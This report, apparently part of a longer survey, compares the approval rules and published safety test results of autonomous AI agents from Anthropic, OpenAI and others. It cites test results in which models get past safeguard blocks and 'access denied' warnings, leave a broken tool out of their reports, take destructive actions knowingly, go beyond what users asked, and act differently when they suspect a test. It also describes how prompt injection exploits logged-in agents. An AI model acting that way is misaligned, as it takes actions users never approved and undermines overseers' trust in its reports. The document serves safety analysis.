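Claude Cowork can run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the user's computer is off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to start with low-risk jobs such as summaries and to check the results after each run. It advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases, open sensitive files or do anything else that is hard to undo. This is close to a reversibility rule for unattended runs, but it is only advice, so a user can still schedule an agent to answer email overnight.

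In Cowork, Claude must ask before permanently deleting files, whichever mode the user has chosen. But Anthropic does not allow permanent deletion at all in the browser. The difference may reflect how people use the two products, since clearing out a folder is an ordinary office task.

Anthropic warns separately about letting Claude operate the whole desktop. Claude asks before it uses each application, but its clicks and typing there do not go through the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. If Claude clicks a link in a permitted application, the link opens even if it leads to an application the user has not permitted.

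The two Anthropic guides are also hard to reconcile on purchases. The Chrome guide rules them out regardless of permissions. The Cowork guide, which covers the same browser tools, recommends manual approval for purchases and holds users responsible for any that Claude makes. That advice may be meant for connected apps. Someone setting up an overnight task could not tell from the guides whether Claude would make a purchase or refuse.

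### Rules for always-on agents

Anthropic made some of this advice mandatory for Claude Duet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes an approval card that appears before Duet makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message. The card shows the proposed action, its destination and its contents, including the recipients. Every payment and every new account needs its own approval. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or get into someone else's account, even if the user approves. The same rules apply to its background routines.

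Press accounts differ on whether Duet pauses before sending every message. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, it pauses before sending a message, signing a document, making a payment or deleting a file. Help Net Security reports that the rule covers only messages that may be sensitive. If the narrower version is right, some software has to decide which messages those are, and Duet could send a routine reply to the wrong client without asking. The Indian Express reports that the check from Claude's automatic mode approves actions that don't need an approval card.

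Anthropic put the approval card and the check outside the model that does the work. A web page can lead the model to attempt a payment, but it can't make the model press "approve", because the model has no access to the card. The separate check then tests whether an action matches what the user intended. This is a stronger design than Operator's, where the model had to decide when to ask the user, but it still relies on the user and the check to notice when an approved action is mistaken.

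Another program searches outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. Duet has instructions never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identity numbers, even when the user asks. Sharing health or financial details requires the user's explicit consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. A user might therefore consent in the morning and be asleep when Duet picks the recipient. When the program blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the program may miss some sensitive information and block some harmless messages.

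Duet makes purchases through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that the business owner approves each purchase, and Duet then pays with a virtual card. A second Stripe connection lets Duet send invoices, change prices and issue refunds. The article mentions approval for each transaction only for purchases, but a refund also takes money out of the business, and a wrong price can lose money on every sale until somebody corrects it. Whether these actions need the owner's approval depends on what Anthropic counts as a payment.

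OpenAI's Dots need consent before they change a password or permanently delete something, and owners can add their own rules. When a Dot starts research by itself, it is limited to read-only tools. This limit is more useful for unattended work than another approval rule, because nobody has to be available to stop an agent whose tools cannot send or delete anything. The Dot can still collect private information that a later action might disclose. Meta's option to let Muse read mail but not send it works the same way.

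Mistral, a French AI company, has a simpler rule for its agent Work. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires a person's approval before Work creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The rule is easy to understand and does not depend on judging how bad a mistake would be, but it requires approval for labeling an email just as it does for sending one. Like the read/write rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested, it would probably miss data leaks that happen when an agent merely fetches a web page.

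### Rules for people who build agents

In its guide for companies that build their own browser agents on its models, OpenAI asks developers to put safety controls in their software as well as in the model's instructions. For example, software that blocks sites outside an approved list works even if the model misunderstands its instructions.

OpenAI recommends running the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, with a list of permitted sites and actions. It also says users should keep control of purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other hard-to-reverse actions. Text on the screen never counts as permission, including a notice that the user has already agreed to a payment.

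OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, which is stricter than asking for confirmation at the "Submit" button. This is sensible because some websites send text to their servers while the user is still typing. Typing an amount into a payment form usually does nothing until somebody presses "Pay", but typing a medical history may do harm before the form is submitted.

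Developers should also set limits on steps, time or cost and let people cancel a run. OpenAI's sample program stops after 20 model responses and tells the developer to inspect the last result. A limit like this stops an agent that keeps repeating a mistake, but it can also stop a task halfway, for example after the agent has booked a hotel but before it has booked the train there. A saga would undo the completed step by cancelling the hotel. OpenAI's short list of safety controls leaves this kind of repair to the developer.

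Anthropic's rules for such agents are harder to determine. *Agentic Use*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies and sells compliance analysis, summarises a clause of Anthropic's usage policy. According to the summary, developers "must build in human checkpoints" and make the agent prefer cautious, reversible steps. The excerpt it quotes from the policy, as it stood in spring 2026, requires only that the agent prefer reversible actions, and that it do less and confirm with users when it is unsure how far its task extends.

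Under the quoted excerpt, an agent should stop only when it is uncertain, so one that has confidently misread an invoice would not stop. A human checkpoint, by contrast, applies however confident the agent is. The excerpt is also abridged, so it is weak evidence of exactly what Anthropic requires of developers.

Unlike approval rules, the preference for reversible actions affects how an agent carries out a task whether or not anyone is there to answer questions. An agent can archive emails instead of deleting them, save a reply as a draft, or choose the hotel rate that allows cancellation. These choices have little downside for the user, and they leave more that can be recovered if the agent is wrong.

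### The rules compared

| Product or guide | Needs the user's approval | Off limits | When the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Purchases, emails, deletions and other actions with outside effects | Bank transactions, stock trades, high-stakes decisions | Pauses on sensitive sites |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Much the same; separate tests for payments, access changes and high-stakes messages | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Pauses for the rest of the task after entering a sensitive site |
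| Claude in Chrome | In every mode: permission settings, authorisations, sensitive information; more in manual mode | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletion, trades | Scheduled tasks can run |
| Claude Cowork | Permanent file deletion in every mode; each application that Claude operates on the desktop | In Claude in Chrome, that product's list | Scheduled tasks run in the cloud; Anthropic advises against hard-to-undo actions |
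| Claude Duet | Every payment and new account; deletions; at least some messages | Securities trades, transfers between bank accounts, other people's accounts | Background routines follow the same rules |
| OpenAI's guide for developers | Purchases, data transmission, destructive changes, other hard-to-reverse actions | Anything outside the developer's list of permitted sites and actions | The developer sets limits on steps, time or cost |

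Anthropic lets Duet buy things and open accounts if the user approves, but forbids Claude in Chrome to do either, even though Duet works with less supervision. Anthropic probably trusts Duet's approval step more, because nothing Duet reads can fill in the approval card. It also has a commercial reason, since an assistant for small businesses would be a poor product if it couldn't buy office supplies.

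The rules would have different effects on the electrician's invoice, where the agent mistakes the yearly total for the amount due. Operator could have worked in the inbox only while the user was present, and it should have asked before paying. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to pay, so the user would have to, probably with the invoice open. Duet would present a card with the electrician's name and the yearly total. The card would accurately describe the payment Duet was about to make, so the user would need to remember the right amount or find the email to spot the mistake.

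Duet's separate check might not catch the mistake either, because it tests whether an action matches the user's intent, and the user did want to pay the electrician. To catch it, the check would have to compare the payment with the invoice. Afterwards, Duet would probably archive the email without asking, since archiving deletes nothing.

### What is binding

Most of the binding language applies to users. OpenAI's usage policies applied to everyone who used Operator and prohibited them from bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic holds users responsible for Claude's actions, including those it takes in scheduled tasks overnight. Someone who leaves an agent running therefore accepts responsibility for actions they had no chance to see.

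The companies' descriptions of their own products are less firm, because they describe how a safeguard works at the time and the company can change it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as other safeguards improved and it learned from use. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval, because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. An unattended task set up under one version of the rules may therefore later run under another.

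Principles are weaker still. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) says that people should keep control of how an agent pursues its goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, if an agent that manages expenses finds that a company is overspending on software, the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. Anthropic says it aims to follow these principles and expects to revise them. They explain its thinking, but a user could not cite them to insist that a particular agent should have asked for approval.

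Product settings can limit agents more in practice than principles do. Users of Anthropic's apps can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. On business plans, administrators can list the sites that Claude in Chrome may visit or must avoid, and an employee's own permissions do not override a block. These settings apply only if somebody chooses them, and most home users have no administrator to do so.

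Different products can apply different kinds of rule to the same action. Sending an email that cannot be taken back requires an approval card in Duet, at least if the message is sensitive. In Claude in Chrome, the rule depends on the mode the user has selected. Anthropic advises against sending such emails in scheduled Cowork tasks.

### Prevention without undo

Nearly all of these rules apply before the agent acts. One reason for an agent to ask permission is that an action would be hard to reverse, but the documents for Operator, ChatGPT agent, Claude in Chrome and Cowork contain no promise of a way to reverse an action that has gone wrong, or of a saved checkpoint of the user's accounts. Cowork's guide comes closest by advising users to back up important files, which protects a folder on a computer but not a mailbox or a shop's product page.

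Some of the advice applies after the agent has acted. Anthropic tells users to review the results of every scheduled task, and OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome of a run. These checks can help people catch mistakes sooner, but they don't save a copy of what the agent changed. To restore it, the user still depends on whatever history the website keeps.

Duet users can delete its conversation history or reset its memory, but neither reverses anything Duet has done, and either may make repair harder. If Duet has promised a customer a discount and the user then resets its memory, the customer still expects the discount, and the user would have to find the promise in the sent mail. Disconnecting an app stops new access but does not erase what Duet has already stored from it.

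A developer could not promise to undo everything, but it could make many smaller changes reversible. An agent could save the old text of a public profile before rewriting it, or record which folder each email came from before moving 200 of them. The user could then reverse the change even if the website kept no history. Such rules would turn some actions that are only probably reversible into restorable ones. They would not require the agent to ask the user another question, so it could also follow them at night.

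### From watch mode to agents that nobody watches

Under watch mode, an agent had to stop whenever its user left the inbox, so it could not answer mail while the user slept. This ruled out much overnight work, but OpenAI kept watch mode for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

Anthropic's announcements show a gradual move towards unattended work. Its *Release notes* date scheduled browser tasks to 24 November 2025, when Max subscribers could set Claude in Chrome to repeat a job automatically. The same update let Claude carry out an approved plan without asking again until it had finished. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork in February 2026. In March, users could assign work to their computer from a phone and let Claude operate the desktop while they were away. From July, Cowork's scheduled tasks could run with all of the user's devices offline.

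Also in July, Anthropic let its Microsoft 365 connector send email and manage calendar events. Before a company's staff could use this, an administrator of its Microsoft accounts and an administrator of Claude both had to agree. The preview of Duet followed on 21 October. In this sequence, approval moved from the time of the action to the time when someone grants access, so Claude may send a message in September under permission a person gave in July.

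The reason for the change is partly commercial. Anthropic's 2025 framework describes independent operation as what makes agents valuable. An agent that needs a person in front of the screen saves that person little time, especially if it works more slowly than they do.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument in an article on its engineering work. It splits the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Better models and safeguards have lowered the chance of failure, but growing abilities and access have raised the possible damage. Anthropic therefore wants to cap the damage by controlling the agent's environment. It says it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because the possible damage was too great.

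Limiting access is a reasonable approach to unattended agents, since the limits work when nobody is watching. Examples include read-only tools, a short list of permitted sites and a ban on bank transfers. Such limits work less well for accounts in which the useful actions are also the ones that can do damage. An agent that handles a business's correspondence needs to send messages in the owner's name. Narrowing its access protects the bank account, but the agent could still offend the business's customers.

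Watch mode also let users catch mistakes that no approval rule covers. A person watching Operator handle the invoice could have seen it write down the wrong figure, although reading a figure needs no approval. Duet asks about the payment, but by then the mistake has happened. Its task list shows its progress and lets the user give instructions along the way. But users cannot yet view its browser, as NDTV Profit notes, whereas the owner of a Dot can open its screen. Duet's users have to judge what it did on a website from the approval cards, the task list, its reports and what they find when they log in themselves.

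## How often agents err and how often they ask first

An approval rule protects an account only when the agent notices that the rule applies. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight therefore needs to know how often it does the wrong thing and how often it stops before an action that needs approval. OpenAI has published figures for both since January 2025, but it has replaced or rewritten its tests several times, so no single series of results runs from Operator to GPT-6 Astra. Nobody attacks the agent in these tests, so they measure only how it behaves without outside interference.

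### Operator's 13 errors

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected people to set, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
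- two cases of wrongly removing email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

The reminder takes seconds to correct, so OpenAI presumably listed it because a missed dose could cause harm. Restoring the labels is harder than it looks, because the user needs to know which emails had them.

With only 100 prompts, the 13 errors are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%, and the five serious ones with a rate of about 2% to 11%. These ranges assume that the prompts match what people ask for, which OpenAI could only guess before launch.

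OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action to see how often the agent asked for confirmation. On average, it asked in 92% of the cases that required one. OpenAI also wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, but did not show how it reached that figure.

Confirmations can prevent a share *a* × *r* × *n* of harmful errors, where *a* is the share of errors that pass through an action needing confirmation, *r* is recall, and *n* is the share of those errors that the user notices when asked. If *r* is 0.92, the claimed 90% reduction requires *a* × *n* to be about 0.98. Almost every harmful error would have to reach a confirmation, and the user would have to catch almost all of them. If the user catches only half, the reduction is at most 46%.

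### Rescoring the first agents

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. On the same confirmation test, OpenAI (2025) measured 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the set. ChatGPT agent followed in July and scored 91.0%. The table with that score also lists the two Operator versions at 90.8% and 92.1%, below the 92% and 94% OpenAI had published for them earlier. Since the same product's score can drop by one or two points between tables, a one-point difference between products means little.

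OpenAI called 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were "false negatives", cases where the agent behaved correctly but the scoring counted a miss. It published no corrected figure.

In tests of critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of changes to access permissions, 99.9% of high-stakes messages and 100.0% of financial transactions. OpenAI also tested it by hand on eight tasks in which it might carelessly share private data, and it passed all eight. That is weak evidence, since an agent that failed a quarter of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

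ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse outright, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. If it fails to refuse, asking for confirmation is the next safeguard, which makes its near-perfect confirmation score on transactions all the more important.

### Confirmation rules that developers can change

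Operator and ChatGPT agent learned a single set of confirmation rules in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow both OpenAI's policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that the developer writes into the model's instructions. OpenAI can now change its rules quickly, and developers can require more or fewer confirmations. The company also built a new version of the confirmation test and ran it on older models for comparison.

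| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Other confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 100% | 99% | 93% |

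The last three models belong to one family, in which Sol is the flagship and Luna is the cheapest. The general score hardly changed over these months, even though the models became much more capable in other ways. They still skipped about one required question in 16. The drop on payments, from 100% to 98% for Sol, could be noise, but Sol still made about one test payment in 50 without asking.

If an overnight task contains ten actions that need confirmation, and the agent has a 93% chance of asking before each one, it will fail to ask at least once in about 52% of runs. This assumes that the misses are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent is more likely to miss the same awkward kind of action every time, so some runs would have no misses and others several.

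Scores under a developer's policy measure whether the model asks when its instructions tell it to ask. If the policy lets the agent send routine email freely, the agent can follow it perfectly and still send a note to the wrong client. A score of 94% therefore shows only that the model usually asked when the policies OpenAI tested required it.

### What recall leaves out

Recall is the share of necessary questions that an agent asked. It doesn't account for unnecessary ones, so an agent that paused before every click would score 100%. To judge how tiresome an agent is, users would also need to know its precision, the share of its questions that were necessary. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and classes them as a form of deception, but the computer-use scores include no similar measure.

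The content of the question doesn't count either. If the agent that misread the electrician's invoice asks "Shall I pay this amount?", the test counts this as a success. Recall doesn't measure whether a real user would notice the wrong figure, and a test with a simulated user couldn't measure that.

A third gap is the overlap between errors and missed confirmation requests. Suppose 5% of tasks contain a serious error and the agent skips 8% of the confirmations it should request. If the two were unrelated, the agent would make a serious error without asking first in 0.4% of tasks. But one misunderstanding can cause both, so the real rate could be higher. An agent that mistakes a "Send" button for a "Save draft" button sends an unwanted message without asking, because it sees no reason to ask. None of the published scores measures how often errors and missed requests occur together, which may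 be the most important missing number for unattended work.

### Overwriting the user's work

OpenAI's 2026 cards also include a test of accidental damage, which measures whether a user's changes survive when an agent works on files in the same workspace. The danger is greatest in clean-up jobs, where the agent has to delete things while the user or another agent is still editing. The first column of figures below gives the share of cases in which the agent avoided a destructive action.

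| Model | Avoided a destructive action | Reverted its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 52% | 57% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a version of the test in which testers deliberately inject user changes and data that the agent could overwrite. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, which had scored 90% in its own system card. The smaller Terra and Luna models scored 81% and 73%.

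OpenAI previously tested and released its models with extra instructions to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to protect the user's data without those instructions, while acting more independently. The five-point drop may be a result of that independence. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by attempting things the user had not requested, though the rates were low.

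An agent can avoid all damage by doing nothing, so OpenAI also scored whether it finished the task correctly without overwriting anything. Sol and GPT-5.5 both did so in 44% of cases. If the damage-avoidance score comes from the same tasks, Sol kept the user's data intact but failed to complete the task correctly in about 39% of them. These were hard tasks, and agents would do better on most everyday ones. Still, a user who finds their data intact can't infer much about whether the agent did the work correctly.

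### Putting its own changes back

Unattended agents badly need to be able to reverse their own changes without touching the user's, and the last two columns of the table concern this ability. OpenAI trained its models to do this after long runs in which the agent has to distinguish its own edits from work that a simulated user did along the way. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the best result, perfect reversion in 52% of cases.

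Avoiding damage and repairing it are evidently separate skills. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions 88% of the time, better than GPT-5.4, but reversed its own changes perfectly in only 1% of cases. GPT-5.4 kept the user's work in 53% of cases and reversed its own changes perfectly in 18%, so it probably often left the user's edits alone but failed to remove all of its own.

Even the 52% comes from an easier setting than a logged-in account. An agent working on files can usually compare an old copy with the new one. On a website, it may have to remember what a profile or price list contained three hours earlier, and by then a customer may have acted on the change. That strengthens the case for saving the old values before each change.

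OpenAI gave no reversion score alongside the overwriting results for GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether the improvement between March and April continued.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated office

OpenAI measured both the outcome of each task and whether GPT-6 Astra asked first. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in realistic email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales applications. The tasks were deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. A "misaligned outcome" is an unintended consequence such as a disclosure of data or a transaction nobody authorised.

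OpenAI ran the models both with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and get approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
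| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Data exfiltration means letting information leave the place where it belongs. Two rarer categories, service disruption and getting around restrictions, never exceeded 1% for these models. The rate of unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate of misaligned outcomes, so each category's rate presumably covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur.

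The largest improvement, from 18.8% to 3.4%, was for agents without the policy. With the policy, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, which is still a large drop and closer to what users will experience. Both comparisons support the claim in OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's. Astra may have already learned most of the policy's content in training. Or its remaining failures may be cases in which it fails to recognise that it needs approval, so a reminder to get approval can't help. The second explanation is more worrying for unattended work. On the transaction tasks, Astra made an unauthorised transaction about once in 23 attempts even with the policy in its instructions.

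GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the confirmation test, but in the simulated office, with the policy, it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases. The tests use different tasks, so the figures don't contradict each other, but using the 2% of missed questions as an estimate of the risk of an unwanted payment would greatly understate that risk on the harder tasks.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks or a margin of error for the office results, so a difference such as 4.3% against 4.5% isn't meaningful. The company also designed the tasks and scored its own models. All the models faced the same tasks, so this doesn't make their ranking wrong, but the absolute rates depend on how difficult OpenAI made the tasks.

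### Closer to ordinary work

A second method uses records of real work. OpenAI took tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, replayed them with a newer model, and used software to flag misbehaviour by severity. Across 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags at severity 3 or above (0.131%), and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, received 42. Astra received about 53% fewer such flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags affected 19.67% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.80% for GPT-6 Sol.

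These rates are probably a better guide to how often serious trouble occurs than results from a test office full of traps. But they cover programmers at an AI company, and OpenAI cautions that they are less informative about how its models behave outside the company.

The models can also suspect that they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. To check for this effect in GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI removed every task in which any of the compared models had written that it suspected a test. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, although a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

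### After a refusal, and in the final report

Some of OpenAI's tests start just after the agent meets an obstacle. In one, an automatic check has blocked an action the agent proposed, with an instruction not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while Astra never did. In another, the application itself shows a warning such as "access denied". Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

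The second result matters for websites because warnings are often all that a site offers. A message that only the workspace owner may change a setting is a cue to stop and ask. An agent that instead reaches the same setting through another menu never asks for confirmation.

Users who were away also rely on the agent's report of what it did. OpenAI gave models tasks that required a web search, with the search tool broken, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. In an updated version of the test, with both models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol did not mention it 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. OpenAI ran these trials without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. Even so, Sol's result is a reason to be cautious about an older model's summary of overnight work, and Astra's shows that training can largely fix this fault.

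### Longer chains of tasks

Dots run on Astra, and OpenAI tested them separately. On a harder selection of the office tasks, with a confirmation policy written for them, severe misalignment occurred in 0.84% of cases.

In another test, the user's permission or the scope of the task changed partway through. Dots handled 45 of 49 episodes correctly, including all 17 in which somebody explicitly changed a permission. OpenAI considered the boundaries in the four failed episodes somewhat ambiguous. A third set of 151 tasks contained misleading notifications that nudged the agent towards an unjustified action. OpenAI recorded no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

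Agents did less well on chained tasks, in which they received an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same environment. The limits on what an agent could do often changed between tasks without notice, and it had to work out the new ones from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. No run produced a severe breach, but 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten had a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

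A longer chain of tasks inevitably raises the error rate, because it offers more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The measured rate was 19.7%, which suggests that the risk per task grows as the agent accumulates context. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it made, so the gap could be due to chance. The finding is a concern for assistants that work for weeks, since they may do twelve tasks in a morning.

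OpenAI judged that a reasonable user might not strongly object to such violations. That seems fair for an unrequested edit to a shared document, but not for a clinic's assistant that copies a detail from one patient's booking into another's. A test with invented data can't measure that harm.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published tests of a similar problem, mainly for programming. One used transcripts of real Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or killing jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each transcript just before the destructive act, had models continue from there, and used another model to judge whether the next action was destructive. Because every test starts where a model had previously done something destructive, the resulting rates don't measure how often such situations arise.

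Two outside summaries of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview give slightly different results for this test. According to *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.6 was destructive in about 40% of continuations of its own transcripts and Mythos Preview in about 15%. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the ranges were 40–48% and 18–25%. In both summaries, Mythos Preview was destructive about half as often or less. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* also reports that in a test of destructive actions on production systems, the live systems a business runs on, failures fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

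The improvement since then has been uneven. Anthropic wrote that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with its predecessor. It also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals, and its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line as it did so. Unlike mistaking "Send" for "Save draft", this failure would not be fixed by better recognition of risky actions, because the model had already recognised the risk and went ahead without asking.

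The agentic-safety tests that Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 5 cover misuse, influence operations and prompt injection. These tests involve people who intend harm, so they don't measure how often the model asks for confirmation during legitimate tasks.

Google's published evidence measures whether agents complete the tasks users give them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* uses two collections of web tasks scored this way, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager. A completion rate counts all failures equally, so an agent that gives up at the checkout scores the same as one that orders the wrong sofa, although only the second leaves the user with something to undo.

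### The same task ten times

People who schedule an agent usually try the task first and let it run if it works. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how well one success predicts another by running agents repeatedly on each task from the same starting point. The tasks came from OSWorld, a set of computer tasks in web browsers, office software and other programs.

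An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

The researchers measured reliability with Pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeed, the task scores C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the proportion of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. Pass^k is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task that succeeds in two of three runs scores 2/3 on Pass^1 (the ordinary success rate), 1/3 on Pass^2 and 0 on Pass^3.

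| Agent | One run succeeds | Three runs all succeed | If the first run succeeds, chance that the next two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. After one successful trial, the best of these agents still had about a one-in-eight chance of failing at least one of the next two runs. The models date from 2025 and early 2026. Current ones would presumably do better, though perhaps by less than their higher average scores suggest.

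The figures also show that Claude nearly always succeeds at some tasks and hardly ever at others. If it had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row only 35% of the time, but the actual figure was 61.2%. Several trial runs of a particular job are therefore much more informative than a benchmark average.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated why agents fail on some repeats of a task. Removing the randomness from three smaller models' word choice made two of them more reliable and the third less so, and all three still failed on some repeats. Cosmetic changes to the screen that didn't affect the task lowered Claude's three-run score from 61.2% to 55.7%. Shops and banks often adjust their pages, so an agent running a scheduled browser task will regularly encounter such changes.

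Rewriting each task to spell out what counted as success helped more, raising GPT-5's three-run score from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Feedback helped further. After a failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent what had gone wrong and let it try again up to five times, which brought GPT-5 to 63.2% and Claude to 70.6%. Both methods relied on the benchmark's scoring program, which real users don't have. Real users also often realize what they meant only when they see the wrong result.

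The researchers conclude that agents should resolve ambiguity by interacting with the user. This is sensible when the user is present, but an unattended agent has nobody to ask. The user can instead clear up ambiguities during supervised trial runs, for instance by telling the agent to pay the amount marked "due this month" and never a running total.

Every repeated run in the study began from the same state, but a scheduled task on a real account starts from whatever the last run left behind. If Monday's run archives an electrician's invoice without paying it, Tuesday's run will accurately report that the inbox contains no invoice to pay, but the bill will still be unpaid.

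## Attacks through web content

The error rates so far come from tests in which nobody was trying to mislead the agent. On the open web, strangers write much of what an agent reads, and some of them may try to mislead it. If the agent isn't logged in anywhere, a successful prompt injection can do little more than produce a wrong answer. In a logged-in session, it can also lead the agent to send, buy or share things as the account holder.

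Hostile text on one site can cause damage on another. An agent comparing vacuum cleaners may read a customer review while signed in to the user's mailbox, and the reviewer may then be able to influence what the agent does there. OpenAI expected prompt injections to do more damage with ChatGPT agent than with its earlier products because the agent could reach more tools at once.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The original example was a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission could name the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler would overwrite it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) applies the idea to browser agents. The agent uses the authority of the user's session on a target that a web page supplies, and nothing checks that the user meant the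 authority to be used on that target.

### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have defended against hostile pages with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on a page from one origin from reading pages from another. Two pages share an origin only if their protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number all match. A person can therefore have a malicious page open in one tab and a bank account in the next, and the malicious page can't read the balance.

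The policy also applies when one page contains another. Many pages display advertisements or payment forms in an embedded frame loaded from a different site. The page and the frame can't read each other's contents.

The same-origin policy allows people to copy and paste information between sites because the user has chosen to do it. A browser agent does much the same thing automatically when it reads a page on one site, keeps the content in its conversation, and types something on another site. No script crosses between the two sites, so the browser does not block the transfer.

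Websites check that a request comes from their own form, which protects them against requests that another site has forged. Hossen points out that this check doesn't help against a misled agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it.

### Seven browsers tested

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examines how seven products handle this rule. The two University of Washington researchers built test websites and tried each product by hand in January and February 2026.

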